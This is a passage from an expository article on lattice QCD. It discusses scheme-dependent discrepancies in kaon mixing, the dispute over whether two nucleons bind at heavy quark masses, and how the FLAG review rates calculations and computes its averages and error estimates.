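From the same simulations, Alexandrou and colleagues obtain two values for the isospin-symmetric part of their result, 714.8 ± 7.4 with the Theory Initiative's definition of isospin-symmetric QCD and 720.0 ± 6.9 with the one FLAG recommends. Both definitions fix the masses of the pion, the kaon and the D_s meson (a charm and a strange quark) at the same values. They differ only in the input that sets the scale. The Theory Initiative fixes *w*₀ at 0.17236 fm, and FLAG fixes the pion decay constant at 130.5 MeV.

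The two definitions also have different isospin-breaking corrections, so the gap of 5.2 is not an error. If the real value is 714.9, the correction is 0.1 in the Theory Initiative's scheme and must be about −5.1 in FLAG's.

The gap is smaller than this collaboration's error bar but one and a half times the total error of BMW's hybrid result. Two groups with that precision could disagree noticeably because of their definitions alone, or the difference in definitions could hide a real disagreement of the same size. Groups can avoid this by comparing only the full physical quantity, but they lose the separate check on the isospin-symmetric part, where most of the independent work has gone. Alternatively, they can quote results in more than one scheme, as Alexandrou and colleagues and RBC/UKQCD have done.

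### Kaon mixing

A neutral kaon can turn into its own antiparticle. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, the number B_K describes the effect of the strong force on this process. If unknown heavy particles also contribute, theorists need four more numbers, B₂ to B₅. FLAG's 2024 review lists B₅ as 0.691 ± 0.014 from simulations with three flavours of quark in the vacuum (up, down and strange), and as 0.49 ± 0.03 ± 0.03 from simulations that also include charm. The four-flavour value is 29 percent lower, a gap of about 4.5 standard deviations. B₄ shows a similar discrepancy.

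Charm quarks are an unlikely explanation because they are heavy and so rarely appear in the vacuum at these energies. Aoki and colleagues expect simulations with three and four flavours to be about equally good for most quantities. Physicists instead suspect renormalisation, the step that converts a raw lattice number into the convention particle theorists use.

Most groups do this conversion in two stages. They first impose a condition on how quarks with a chosen momentum scatter, which they can evaluate on the lattice without any expansion. They then use perturbation theory to convert from that condition to the standard convention, for example at an energy of 3 GeV. In the older condition, RI-MOM, no momentum flows into the operator that describes the mixing, so very light pions can distort the scattering, and the analyst has to estimate and subtract their effect. In a newer condition,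 RI-SMOM, momentum does flow through the operator, which suppresses the distortion almost completely.

RBC/UKQCD applied both conditions to its own data. *Neutral Kaon mixing beyond the Standard Model*, a 2015 conference paper, had already identified RI-MOM and its pion subtraction as the apparent source of the tension. *Neutral Kaon Mixing Beyond the Standard Model with n_f=2+1 Chiral Fermions* (2016) gives the full comparison. With RI-MOM, the collaboration's B₄ and B₅ agreed with those of the European Twisted Mass collaboration (ETM), which had also used RI-MOM. With RI-SMOM, they agreed with those of the SWME collaboration, which had converted its results with one-loop perturbation theory, keeping only the first correction. The simulations were the same, so changing the conversion alone was enough to shift the results from agreement with ETM to agreement with SWME. RBC/UKQCD also reproduced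 ETM's lower values with only three flavours, which is further evidence that charm isn't responsible.

*Recent progress in applying lattice QCD to kaon physics*, a 2017 review, compares seven results for B₄. The four that used RI-MOM came from different groups and agreed with one another, but all four were lower than the two from RI-SMOM and the one from perturbation theory. Counting the groups that agreed would have been a poor way to settle the discrepancy.

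RBC/UKQCD's case against RI-MOM is good but incomplete. *Neutral kaon mixing beyond the Standard Model with nf=2+1 chiral fermions* (2017) reports that different ways of subtracting the pion effect gave somewhat different answers, which may explain at least part of the discrepancy. The perturbative stage may also contribute, because these operators change quickly with energy and the terms omitted from the series could be large. The paper suggests that several such errors may have combined, but doesn't isolate one. One-loop perturbation theory is also rather rough, but it avoids the pion problem, so its agreement with RI-SMOM is some evidence against RI-MOM.

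*Kaon mixing beyond the standard model with physical masses* (2024) added a third lattice spacing and data at the physical light-quark mass, and the pattern remained. The results from two versions of RI-SMOM both agree with SWME's. The paper also notes a similar discrepancy in the mixing of neutral B mesons.

In this case, one group found the probable cause by applying both the old method and a newer one to the same data. This took about a year once the group had a second lattice spacing. Nine years after the first diagnosis, FLAG's tables still contained both values, because the four-flavour number comes from ETM's calculation. The most direct way to settle the question would be to convert ETM's own lattice data with RI-SMOM and see whether B₅ rises to about 0.69.

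### Do two heavy nucleons bind?

In nature a proton and a neutron bind weakly to form the deuteron, while two neutrons (a "dineutron") don't quite bind. Early lattice calculations of these pairs used quarks much heavier than the real ones because this reduces the noise. It wasn't obvious beforehand whether heavier quarks would strengthen or weaken the attraction, and for more than a decade lattice groups gave opposite answers.

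The NPLQCD collaboration found that both pairs bind in *Light Nuclei and Hypernuclei from Quantum Chromodynamics* (Beane, Chang and colleagues, 2012). It simulated boxes 3.4, 4.5 and 6.7 fm wide, all at a lattice spacing of 0.145 fm. With a pion mass of about 800 MeV, the binding energies were around 20 MeV, compared with 2.2 MeV for the real deuteron. A second group reported bound pairs at a pion mass of 510 MeV in *Bound states of multi-nucleon channels in N_f=2+1 lattice QCD* (2012). It checked how the energy changed with box size, because a bound pair keeps its binding energy in a large box, while the energy shift of an unbound pair shrinks toward zero.

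The HAL QCD collaboration found no binding. It measures how the correlation function depends on the distance between the nucleons, derives a potential from that, and solves a Schrödinger equation, rather than reading an energy directly from the correlation function. *Nuclear physics from lattice simulations* (2012) notes that at a pion mass near 800 MeV, HAL QCD found both pairs unbound while NPLQCD found them deeply bound.

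#### The energy is hard to read

The interaction energy is only about 0.1 percent of the total energy of two nucleons, and the excited states are very close in energy to the lowest state. The lowest excitations are the same two nucleons moving apart with a little momentum. In a box 4.2 fm wide, with nucleons of 1,603 MeV, the gap is about 55 MeV, so the contamination from excited states takes 3.6 fm of time to fall by a factor of 2.7. Noise overwhelms the signal after about 2 fm, so no single correlation function reaches the region where the lowest state dominates.

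The early calculations created the pair with a "hexaquark" operator, which puts all six quarks at one point, and removed it with an operator for two separate nucleons. When the two operators are the same, every exponential in the correlation function has a positive coefficient, and the apparent energy can only fall towards the true one. With different operators, some coefficients can be negative, so excited states can partly cancel and produce a false plateau, where the apparent energy is steady but wrong.

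*Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass* (Bulava, Clark and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example from five exponentials with realistic low-lying gaps and no deeply bound state. The coefficients were chosen so that the curve passes through four of the published deuteron points. The apparent energy calculated from these coefficients, at a spacing of 0.145 fm, is as follows.

| Time separation (grid steps) | Time separation (fm) | Apparent energy minus true energy (MeV) |
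|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | −20 |
| 15 | 2.2 | −23 |
| 20 | 2.9 | −22 |
| 40 | 5.8 | −14 |
| 100 | 14.5 | −3 |

Between 10 and 20 steps the energy barely changes, and the error is about as large as the binding that NPLQCD reported. An analyst could see the curve rise only with data far beyond the reach of any simulation. Bulava and colleagues stress that this shows how the mistake could have happened but doesn't prove that it did.

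#### From suspicion to a shared test

For years many lattice physicists thought the problem lay with HAL QCD, because the systematic errors of its potential method were less well understood. HAL QCD examined the criticisms and, according to *Towards grounding nuclear physics in QCD* (2019), found no obvious fault. HAL QCD's *Are two nucleons bound in lattice QCD for heavy quark masses?* (2017) also challenged the reported bound states. It used the standard formula that relates energies in a box to scattering to test whether they were consistent, and pointed to plateaus that disagreed with one another.

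Groups then applied the variational method to pairs of nucleons. They created and removed each pair with the same large set of operators, each describing two nucleons with definite momenta. *Two-nucleon S-wave interactions at the SU(3) flavor-symmetric point with m_ud≃m_s^phys* (2020) did this at a pion mass close to the one NPLQCD had used, and its results strongly disfavoured bound states. But it left out the hexaquark operator, so critics could argue that it had missed the bound state for that reason, and the paper acknowledged that it could not settle the dispute.

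Nearly all groups had worked at one lattice spacing, assuming that grid errors mostly cancel when one subtracts the energy of two single baryons. Green (2021), in *Weakly bound H dibaryon from SU(3)-flavor-symmetric QCD*, tested this for the H dibaryon, a hypothetical particle with two up, two down and two strange quarks. At zero spacing its binding energy was 4.56 MeV, with a statistical error of 1.13 MeV and a systematic error of 0.63 MeV. On the coarsest of the six grids it was above 30 MeV, according to *Nuclear Forces for Precision Nuclear Physics* (2022). This large change makes less secure the judgement in *Lattice QCD and baryon-baryon interactions* (2020) that grid errors could not explain the gap between HAL QCD's and other groups' binding energies for this particle.

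Bulava and colleagues, of the Baryon Scattering (BaSc) collaboration, eliminated most of these explanations by applying all the methods to one ensemble. They used 1,490 configurations with a pion mass of 714 MeV and a lattice spacing of 0.086 fm. The variational method ruled out a bound deuteron by more than 5 standard deviations and a bound dineutron by about 2.5. Adding a hexaquark operator, on a subset of the data, produced one extra state high in the spectrum and left the low energies unchanged. They also calculated the HAL QCD potential, which no collaboration other than HAL QCD had done before, and found qualitative agreement with the variational result.

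*Interaction between two hadrons in lattice QCD* (2025) says there is a consensus that no bound pairs exist at heavy pion masses, at least at the spacings studied. It adds that later work that relied on the bound states, such as calculations of the properties of light nuclei, no longer had a basis. Thirteen years passed between the first clear conflict in 2012 and the shared test.

#### NPLQCD's answer

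Rather than simply accept this, NPLQCD repeated the comparison at a pion mass of about 800 MeV in *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of multi-hadron systems* (Detmold, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), using some 21 million quark sources, ten times more than earlier studies. The analysis with matching operators and the older one with different operators gave deuteron energies that differ by 0.0134 ± 0.0004 in lattice units. That is only 0.6 percent of the total energy but more than thirty times the statistical error. Because both analyses used the same configurations, at least one must rest on a false assumption about which states dominate. Detmold and colleagues also found that the old correlation functions had not settled over the available times, which casts doubt on the original evidence for binding.

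However, they argue that the newer analyses rely on an assumption too. They calculated bounds on the energies that hold regardless of the excited states, but these were too wide to show whether the pairs bind. To get useful bounds, analysts have to assume that no low-energy state is missing from the spectrum.

Detmold and colleagues illustrated the danger with two sets of artificial data that had realistic noise. In one, the lowest energy was 2.402 in grid units. In the other, they split that state into a bound state at 2.392 and a second state at 2.4045. The variational analysis gave practically the same answer for both sets and missed the bound state. The older type of analysis also gave the same answer for both, but it reported a low energy even when no such state existed. Much larger simulated samples eventually revealed the difference. They conclude that without assumptions about the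 spectrum, the nature of the lowest states remains unresolved.

Bulava and colleagues objected to an earlier toy model from the NPLQCD side because it worked only if certain operators had exactly zero overlap with certain states. Small overlaps removed the advantage of the old method. That objection is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the 2026 example, which has no exact zeros. The remaining question is whether QCD with heavy quarks is likely to have an extra state so close to another one. Detmold and colleagues point out that real nucleons are finely balanced between binding and not binding, so such a coincidence isn't absurd. Still, saying that a hidden state is possible is a much weaker claim than the one made in 2012. Little evidence for binding remains, and HAL QCD, using a quite different method, finds no sign of it either.

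#### Lighter quarks

The newest calculations use pion masses closer to the physical value. *Two-nucleon systems at m_π≈292 MeV from lattice QCD* (2026) finds virtual states in both channels, meaning that the attraction falls just short of binding. *Two-nucleon scattering amplitudes at light quark masses from lattice QCD* (Baeza-Ballesteros, Baião-Raposo and colleagues, 2026) reports BaSc's results at pion masses of about 200 and 280 MeV. These results also favor virtual states, though in some cases by little more than one standard deviation.

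A companion letter, *Quark-mass dependence of two-nucleon scattering* (2026), combines these results with the known behaviour of real nucleons to estimate the pion mass at which the deuteron becomes unbound. Two versions of nuclear effective theory give 213 ± 13 and 228 ± 13 MeV. In this picture the real deuteron, at a pion mass of 135 MeV, is bound, and heavier quarks weaken the attraction, as HAL QCD's early results had suggested. The simulation at 200 MeV should then show a bound deuteron, but its central value does not, which is a mild tension. Both light ensembles have the same lattice spacing, 0.064 fm, and grid errors are the main outstanding uncertainty according to the letter, which is a serious gap given the experience with the H dibaryon.

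### Disagreements that are still open

The pion–nucleon sigma term is the part of the nucleon's mass that comes from the masses of its up and down quarks. FLAG's 2024 averages are 60.9 ± 6.5 MeV from simulations with four quark flavours and 42.2 ± 2.4 MeV from those with three, and they differ by 2.7 standard deviations. Groups can calculate the sigma term directly as a matrix element or measure how the nucleon's mass changes with the quark mass. Nucleon–pion excited states can contaminate the direct method, so they are an obvious possible cause of the discrepancy. As with B₅, charm quarks are probably not the reason, and the number of flavours mostly reflects which groups and methods went into each average. The comparison revealed the discrepancy but isn't enough to identify its cause.

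Lattice results for the form factors of several B and D meson decays disagree. A form factor describes how the probability of such a decay depends on the momentum that the lighter meson carries away. Experimenters need form factors to extract constants of the Standard Model from their data. Tsang lists five decays, including B to pion and D to kaon, for which FLAG had to widen the error of its average because of the disagreement. The error for a sixth, B to an excited D meson, also has to be widened when lattice and experimental data are combined.

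RBC/UKQCD has found a possible cause for some of these. Two functions, f₊ and f₀, describe a decay into a pion or kaon. A group can extrapolate them directly to zero lattice spacing and physical quark masses, or it can extrapolate two combinations of them, f∥ and f⊥, and convert the results. The pairs are mathematically equivalent, so both routes should give the same answer. But for the decay of a B_s meson (a bottom and a strange quark) to a kaon, RBC/UKQCD found that they give significantly different values of f₀ when the kaon moves fast, even with a full error budget. The Fermilab Lattice and MILC collaborations saw similar differences in D decays. Such a disagreement means that at least one of the extrapolation formulas leaves out something that matters. Because f₊ and f₀ must be equal at one end of the kaon's energy range, an error in f₀ can spread to f₊ and from there to the constant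 that experimenters want.

As with kaon mixing, the clue came from a group that tried two methods on its own data. The other causes are harder to find because each calculation combines several extrapolations in one fit. Bottom quarks are too heavy for most grids, so many groups simulate lighter quarks and extrapolate up in mass, while also taking the grid spacing to zero and covering the whole range of momenta. The lightest of these quarks give the least noisy data, so the points furthest from the real bottom quark's mass influence the fit most.

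Tsang therefore proposes benchmark quantities modelled on the muon window. Groups would agree on a few intermediate quark masses and publish the form factor at those masses and zero lattice spacing, for example with both mesons at rest, where no extrapolation in momentum is needed. A disagreement already present in these values would come from the continuum extrapolation or an earlier step, while one that appeared only in the final results would come from the extrapolation in quark mass or momentum. The groups had not yet agreed on the masses in 2025, and the scheme also needs more calculations, since only a few exist for many of these decays.

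## FLAG's ratings and averages

A particle theorist who needs the mass of the strange quark can choose from eleven lattice results that are good enough to use. They use different discretisations, box sizes and quark masses, and some disagree. Few people outside lattice QCD could judge which to trust. FLAG reduces the eleven to two numbers, 92.4 ± 1.0 MeV from simulations with three flavours of quark in the vacuum and 93.5 ± 0.6 MeV from those that also include charm. Aoki and colleagues say the group aims to answer the question "What is currently the best lattice value for a particular quantity?"

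### Who does the rating

FLAG formed in November 2007 and published its first review, on light quarks only, in 2010. By its second review, in 2013, it had merged with another averaging group and had 28 members, according to *Lattice inputs to Flavor Physics* (2015). The 2024 edition is the sixth and has 31 authors.

Eight working groups write the chapters, and an editorial board of three coordinates them. An advisory board of five, with members from America, Europe and Asia or Oceania, helps settle disputes and approves the final text. The members of a working group must belong to different collaborations. FLAG already had this rule in *Review of lattice results concerning low-energy particle physics* (2016), when it required the three members of each group to come from three collaborations. In general, nobody rates a paper they co-wrote, and FLAG consults each collaboration about the ratings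 of its own calculations.

These rules are necessary because the field is small. For example, Peter Petreczky is one of the three members of the working group on the strong coupling, and one of the two new three-flavour results in that chapter is his. Under the rule, his two colleagues rate his paper, but the raters and the people they rate still largely belong to the same community.

FLAG therefore also asks outsiders to read the draft. It first did so for *FLAG Review 2019* (2019) and again for *FLAG Review 2021* (2021). One lattice expert and one particle theorist who doesn't work on the lattice review each chapter, except that the chapter on scale setting had only a lattice expert in 2024. The fifteen reviewers of the 2024 edition were not anonymous and discussed their comments with the authors. The lattice experts may be former FLAG members, so they aren't always complete outsiders.

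FLAG averages only results that have passed peer review at a journal, apart from straightforward updates of published work. The process is slow. Work on the 2024 edition began with a meeting at CERN in January 2023, and the cut-off for new papers was 30 April 2024. FLAG posted the review online that November, and the 437-page journal version came out in *Physical Review D* in 2026 (Aoki et al.). Del Debbio, Petreczky and Sint (2025), in *FLAG's 2024 report and future directions*, put the time between reports at two to three years. A result that just misses the cut-off must wait that long, unless the working group adds it to one of the occasional updates on FLAG's website. FLAG met in Edinburgh in May 2026 to discuss its future direction (FLAG, 2026).

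### Stars, circles and squares

FLAG gives each calculation a coloured symbol for each major source of systematic error. A green star means the simulation's parameters allow satisfactory control of the error. An open green circle means they allow a reasonable attempt at estimating it, though the attempt could be improved. A red square means they are unlikely to allow reasonable control. FLAG leaves any result with even one red square out of its average.

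For most quantities, the 2024 criteria are as follows. M is the lightest pion mass in the simulation, and L is the size of the largest box at that mass.

| Source of error | Green star | Open green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Chiral extrapolation | M below 200 MeV, with three or more pion masses; or two masses, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | M from 200 to 400 MeV, with three or more masses; or two masses, with M below 200 MeV; or a single mass within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
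| Continuum extrapolation | At least three spacings, at least two of them below 0.1 fm, and (a_max/a_min)² at least 2 | At least two spacings, at least one of them below 0.1 fm, and (a_max/a_min)² at least 1.4 |
| Finite volume | (M/200 MeV)² exp(4 − ML) below 1, or at least three volumes | (M/200 MeV)² exp(3 − ML) below 1, or at least two volumes |

Anything else gets a red square. The continuum rule assumes a discretisation whose errors start at *a*², and other discretisations need one more lattice spacing. The volume rule assumes that every box is more than 2 fm wide, and its form comes from the chiral perturbation theory described earlier.

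Some quantities also need renormalisation. FLAG gives a star for a nonperturbative method, and a circle for perturbation theory to one loop or more if the paper includes a reasonable estimate of the omitted terms.

Staggered quarks produce several kinds of pion with different masses at nonzero lattice spacing. For the pion mass, FLAG uses their root-mean-square average, which is stricter than using the lightest. In one staggered calculation from 2009, the lightest pion had a mass of 224 MeV, but the average was 258 MeV.

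### Rating an invented calculation

Suppose a group simulates pions with masses of 180, 250 and 320 MeV on grids with spacings of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07 fm. Its largest box at the lightest mass is 4.0 fm wide. It renormalises with one-loop perturbation theory and makes a reasonable estimate of the missing higher-order terms.

1. The lightest pion is below 200 MeV and there are three masses, so the chiral extrapolation gets a star.
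2. There are three spacings, two of them below 0.1 fm, and (0.12/0.07)² is 2.9. The continuum extrapolation gets a star.
3. ML is 180 × 4.0/197, or 3.65. The test for a star gives 0.9² × exp(0.35) = 1.15, which is too large. The test for a circle gives 0.9² × exp(−0.65) = 0.42, so the volume gets a circle.
4. The renormalisation gets a circle.

The result has no red squares, so it can enter the average once a journal has published it. It would have received a star for volume if the box had been 4.2 fm, or if there had been two more simulations in smaller boxes, because three volumes qualify for a star whatever the formula gives.

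Without the 0.07 fm grid, the continuum rating would fall to a circle, since (0.12/0.09)² is 1.8. A group with grids at only 0.09 and 0.08 fm would get a red square, although both are finer than 0.12 fm, because their squared ratio is just 1.27. Two points so close together don't determine the slope of an extrapolation well.

FLAG doesn't review the muon window, but it is a good test of the continuum rule. RBC/UKQCD's 2018 value used two lattice spacings, which would get a circle, and the 2023 update added a third, which would raise the rating to a star. A circle would have been a fair rating for the 2018 calculation, given how far the result moved in the update.

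### What the symbols leave out

In the first two editions, FLAG used the symbols to rate how reliable a paper's quoted systematic errors were. Since 2016 it has used them to rate only whether the simulation's parameters make well-controlled errors possible, not how the data were then analysed.

The three spacings in the worked extrapolation earn a star whether the analyst fits a straight line, which misses the true value by two standard deviations, or includes an *a*⁴ term, which removes the bias.

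The symbols also don't separate better and worse versions of a method. FLAG gives a star to any nonperturbative renormalisation, including the RI-MOM condition that probably caused the discrepancy in kaon mixing.

FLAG discusses the analysis in the text of each chapter. A working group can leave a result with no red squares out of its average, for example because the authors gave only a statistical error or obviously forgot an important contribution. Aoki and colleagues say this is rare.

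The working groups also use judgement in applying the symbols. The ALPHA collaboration calculated light-quark masses with pion masses down to 200 MeV, the boundary between a star and a circle. FLAG gave it a circle because the chiral extrapolation was a large part of the error. A later ALPHA calculation of the charm-quark mass also reached 200 MeV, and FLAG gave it a star because the extrapolation mattered less. Both decisions make sense, but a reader who sees only the symbols would conclude that one simulation had lighter pions than the other.

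### How the criteria have changed

FLAG reconsiders its criteria for every edition. *Review of lattice results concerning low energy particle physics* (2013) tightened some of the rules for light quarks, and the limit on the pion mass, among others, has become stricter over the years. As more groups simulate at or near the physical masses, FLAG can tighten its criteria and still have results to average.

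FLAG loosened another rule in the same edition. In 2010 it gave a red square to every result with one-loop renormalisation. By 2013 it had decided that this was too harsh, since authors often estimate the error from the missing terms carefully and reliably. The looser rule still applies, though it suits some quantities badly. In their chapter on quark masses, Aoki and colleagues warn that one-loop renormalisation is unreliable for these masses and that trustworthy results usually need at least two loops.

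The chapter on nucleons has stricter rules than the rest. The limit for a circle on the chiral extrapolation is 300 MeV instead of 400, because nobody has established how well chiral perturbation theory converges for nucleons. The chapter also has a criterion for excited states, which FLAG made stricter in 2024. To get a circle, a calculation now needs at least three separations between the creation and removal of the nucleon, two of them above 1 fm. Otherwise it gets a red square, and no calculation can get a star. FLAG explains that it chose a criterion anyone can check from a published paper because lattice physicists don't yet agree on which method best controls the error from excited states.

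The new rule didn't exclude any calculation that had earned a star under the old one, and it is still a weak test. The errors of 5 to 10 percent that Bär calculated were for separations of about 2 fm, twice the distance FLAG asks for. A calculation can pass and still have a serious excited-state problem, unless the analysis deals with it.

### Measuring the length of the extrapolation

FLAG has recently added a test that does use the results of the analysis. It compares the value at the finest spacing, Q(a_min), with the extrapolated value, Q(0), and divides the difference by the quoted error of the extrapolated value, σ:

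δ(a_min) = |Q(a_min) − Q(0)| / σ

If δ is large, the authors have extrapolated over a distance many times the error they claim. For the 2024 edition, each working group tried to find δ for every calculation in its averages. FLAG doesn't exclude any result for a large δ, but a working group may multiply the error by

s = max[1, 1 + 2(δ − 3)/3]

before it takes the average. Nothing changes up to δ = 3, and at δ = 6 the error triples.

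When δ is above 3, the rule enlarges the error to sσ = (2/3)|Q(a_min) − Q(0)| − σ. For very precise data, the error is therefore about two thirds of the distance between Q(a_min) and the extrapolated value Q(0), however well the curve fits.

This rule can give better data a larger error, even when the fit is exactly right. In the worked example, the value at 0.06 fm is 201.34, and the fit with an *a*⁴ term gives 200.00 ± 0.61, so δ is 2.2 and the error is unchanged. If the simulations were ten times more precise, the fit would give 200.00 ± 0.06, δ would be 22, and the rule would raise the error to 0.83. The straight line through all three points, which is wrong, has a δ of 3.3, and its error would grow only from 0.25 to 0.30. With real data nobody knows which fit is right, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of a long extrapolation, even though a large δ is not evidence of a mistake and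 a small one doesn't rule a mistake out.

The working groups have used their freedom differently. The ETM collaboration had calculated the ratio of two lengths used for scale setting as 0.8293 ± 0.0007. The scale-setting group applied a factor of 12.3 to the error, corresponding to a δ of about 20, which raised it to 0.008. FLAG's average for the ratio became 0.832 ± 0.006, with an error roughly ten times larger than in its previous web update. In 2026, Kuberski and Sáez published a value of 0.8314 ± 0.0022, which is about one combined standard deviation from ETM's original result, so the factor looks more cautious than necessary in this case.

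The quark-mass group found a δ of about 14 in a calculation of the strange-quark mass but didn't multiply the error by 8, as the formula would have done, because the long extrapolations came from data with much heavier quarks. The group believed these data had little influence on the strange-quark mass. This is a plausible judgement, but another group might have decided otherwise. FLAG doesn't show the enlarged errors in its tables or plots, so readers have to look for these decisions in the text.

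### Calculating an average

Once a working group has decided which results qualify, it combines them with a fixed formula. It adds each result's statistical and systematic errors in quadrature to get a total error σᵢ, and weights the result by 1/σᵢ². In an invented example with three results for one quantity, A is 100.0 with two errors of 1.0 each, B is 102.0 with errors of 1.0 and 0.5, and C is 104.0 with a single error of 2.0.

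| Result | Value | Total error | Weight | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| B | 102.0 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| C | 104.0 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 1.35 |

The weighted mean is 101.68. If the three results were independent, its error would be 0.80.

But suppose A and B used the same configurations, so that their first errors are shared. When FLAG has reason to think that two results share a source of error, it assumes that this part is 100 percent correlated. It then calculates the error of the mean from

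σ_av² = Σ ωᵢ ωⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where the ω's are the weights and the sum runs over all pairs. Cᵢᵢ is the squared total error of result i. For two different results, Cᵢⱼ is the product of the parts of their errors that they share, which is 1.0 × 1.0 for A and B and zero for the other pairs. The shared error adds 2 × 0.32 × 0.52 × 1.0 = 0.33 to the variance, and the error of the mean rises from 0.80 to 0.99.

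Finally, FLAG checks whether the results agree. The contributions to χ² add up to 2.84. Three results and one fitted mean leave two degrees of freedom, so χ² per degree of freedom is 1.42. When this number is above 1, FLAG multiplies the errors by its square root, here 1.19. The final average is 101.7 ± 1.2, with an error almost 50% larger than the simple formula gave.

FLAG uses the correlation to calculate the error of the mean but not the weights. An analyst who used it for both would get 102.15 ± 0.96, because A and B partly repeat each other and A is the less precise of the two. FLAG's method gives up a little precision, but its mean doesn't depend on the assumption that the correlation is 100 percent.

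For the earlier example of four groups with a shared error, FLAG's formula gives the correct 1.1 percent, but only if somebody has noticed the shared source of error. Shared configurations are easy to spot, much easier than a wrong formula that several groups have used. In the chapter on quark masses, FLAG treats HPQCD's 2010 result as fully correlated with MILC's 2009 result because HPQCD used a subset of the same configurations. Three of the five calculations in the average for *w*₀ also rest on one set of configurations.

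The stretching factor doesn't help with this either, since it can only increase an error when results disagree. For the ratio of the strange-quark mass to the average of the up and down masses, the three-flavour results have a χ² per degree of freedom of 0.14, which means they agree considerably better than their errors would suggest. The groups may have been cautious in estimating their errors, or the results may be more correlated than anyone has accounted for. The formula treats both cases the same way.

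### When the results disagree

The four-flavour average for the charm quark's mass shows that stretching an error doesn't always make it cover the results being averaged. In the usual convention at an energy of 3 GeV, three calculations by HPQCD and the Fermilab Lattice, MILC and TUMQCD collaborations give 0.984 or 0.985 GeV, while three by ETM give between 1.036 and 1.058 GeV. FLAG multiplies the error by 2.4 and reports an average of 0.989 ± 0.010 GeV, a range that still excludes all three of ETM's central values.

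Even the stretched error doesn't come close to covering ETM's values, the nearest of which is almost five standard deviations above the average. The other three results dominate the average because their errors are smaller. Stretching assumes that every group has underestimated its errors by the same proportion. If one set of results instead contains an undetected mistake, the solution is to find it, and until then no common factor will describe the errors well.

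Aoki and colleagues suspect that the cause is an underestimated error in either the lattice spacing or the renormalisation. ETM's masses for the light and strange quarks are also high, but the ratios of quark masses, in which such errors largely cancel, agree better. FLAG considered quoting a range wide enough for all six central values, but thought that this would obscure the situation, partly because the three-flavour results also lie below ETM's. It admits that its reasons are not entirely satisfactory. ETM plans to try a finer grid and another renormalisation condition, which should be more informative than any average of the existing numbers.

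New results can also make an average less precise. In 2024 the error on one of the lengths used for scale setting grew because a new twisted-mass calculation disagreed with the staggered ones. The procedure should work this way, since the earlier error was smaller because fewer people had checked the value.

### Averages and estimates

FLAG calls a number an average if it comes from the formula. If the members think the formula misses part of the uncertainty, they instead publish an estimate or a range based on their own assessment of the evidence. In both cases, they use only results without red squares.

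FLAG's use of the word "average" is slightly misleading, because it includes cases where only one calculation has passed. The four-flavour value of B₅, for example, comes from a single ETM calculation. Aoki and colleagues say that they have less confidence in such numbers than in those supported by several methods, but that nobody can quantify this confidence and the quoted errors don't include it. A reader who copies only a value and its error from the summary table loses that information. FLAG lists the original papers next to each number and asks users to cite them, partly to give their authors credit and partly to encourage people to consult them.

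FLAG averages three-flavour and four-flavour results separately for every quantity except the strong coupling, although it thinks combining them might be reasonable for most quantities. Separating them has been useful because it left the discrepancy in kaon mixing visible in the tables. Yet FLAG states in its methods chapter that no significant differences between simulations with different numbers of flavours have appeared in the quantities listed. That is hard to reconcile with the two values of B₅, unless FLAG means only that the number of flavours doesn't cause the difference between them.

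### Separate rules for the strong coupling

The best-known estimate is for the strong coupling, α_s. FLAG set up a working group for it in 2011 and first included results in 2013, according to *Determining the strong coupling* (2018). The standard criteria don't suit α_s because its main error comes from perturbation theory.

To find α_s, a group picks a quantity Q that depends on physics at short distances and has a known expansion,

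Q = c₁α_s + c₂α_s² + c₃α_s³ + …

A lattice calculation of the strong coupling α_s computes a quantity Q, sets it equal to a series in powers of α_s, and solves for α_s. The terms missing from the series are small only if α_s is small, which requires a high energy μ. The grid spacing must then be much shorter than the distance 1/μ, while the box must be large enough to hold a hadron. Computers can usually manage 32 to 96 points across the box, so μ can't go much above 1 to 3 GeV. A method called step scaling avoids this conflict by using a chain of boxes, each half the size of the one before, to follow the coupling up to energies around 100 GeV.

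FLAG relaxes its rules for pion mass and volume in this chapter, since these effects hardly matter here, and uses three other rules. These refer to an effective coupling α_eff, which is Q with any constant term subtracted, then divided by c₁. The three rules are as follows, leaving out some alternative ways to qualify.

| Source of error | Green star | Open green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the comparison | All points have α_eff below 0.2 | All points have α_eff below 0.4, and at least one is at 0.25 or less |
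| Perturbative behaviour | The data follow the series while the size of the missing term changes by a factor of 4 | The same for a factor of 2.25 |
| Continuum extrapolation | Three spacings with aμ below ½ | Three spacings with aμ below 1.5, reaching down to 1 |

The working group also replaces some published errors with its own. Two teams analysed the same lattice data for the force between heavy quarks but got different values for α_s at the mass of the Z boson, the usual reference energy, because they treated the perturbative series differently. The values were 0.1167 and 0.1184, and FLAG based its error on the difference between them. For each method, the next table compares the smallest published error among the accepted calculations with the error FLAG assigns.

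| Method | FLAG's value | Smallest published error | FLAG's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scaling | 0.1185 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Decoupling of heavy quarks | 0.1182 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Force between heavy quarks | 0.1178 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |
| Vacuum polarisation | 0.1186 | 0.0011 | 0.0036 |
| Small loops on the grid | 0.1187 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Heavy-quark currents | 0.1182 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |

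A plain weighted average of these would have an error of about 0.0005. FLAG instead quotes 0.1183 ± 0.0007, using the error of the step-scaling and decoupling results. That error is mostly statistical, and FLAG argues that only a statistical error has an obvious meaning as a probability. FLAG is more cautious here than with most other quantities, for which it usually accepts the errors given in the papers.

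### A bad case with three stars

FLAG reports that its rules for the strong coupling, α_s, have failed at least once, for a simulation of gluons without quarks. Such simulations were once used only to test methods with less computing, but they now contribute to the real-world value of α_s. In the decoupling method, the ALPHA collaboration simulates three quarks and makes them so heavy that the theory behaves as if they weren't there. It then uses the result from simulations without quarks as an input.

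A 2023 calculation of this input, with smoothed gluon fields, earned stars in all three categories. Its quoted error on Λ, the energy scale that determines the coupling, was 1.6 percent. But when the working group varied its treatment of the perturbative series, Λ changed by about 5 percent, even at the smallest coupling in the data. The series for this quantity has unusually large later terms, which the criteria don't take into account. FLAG left the stars in place but assigned an error of 5 percent. The central value agrees well with an earlier step-scaling result, so the calculation may still be right.

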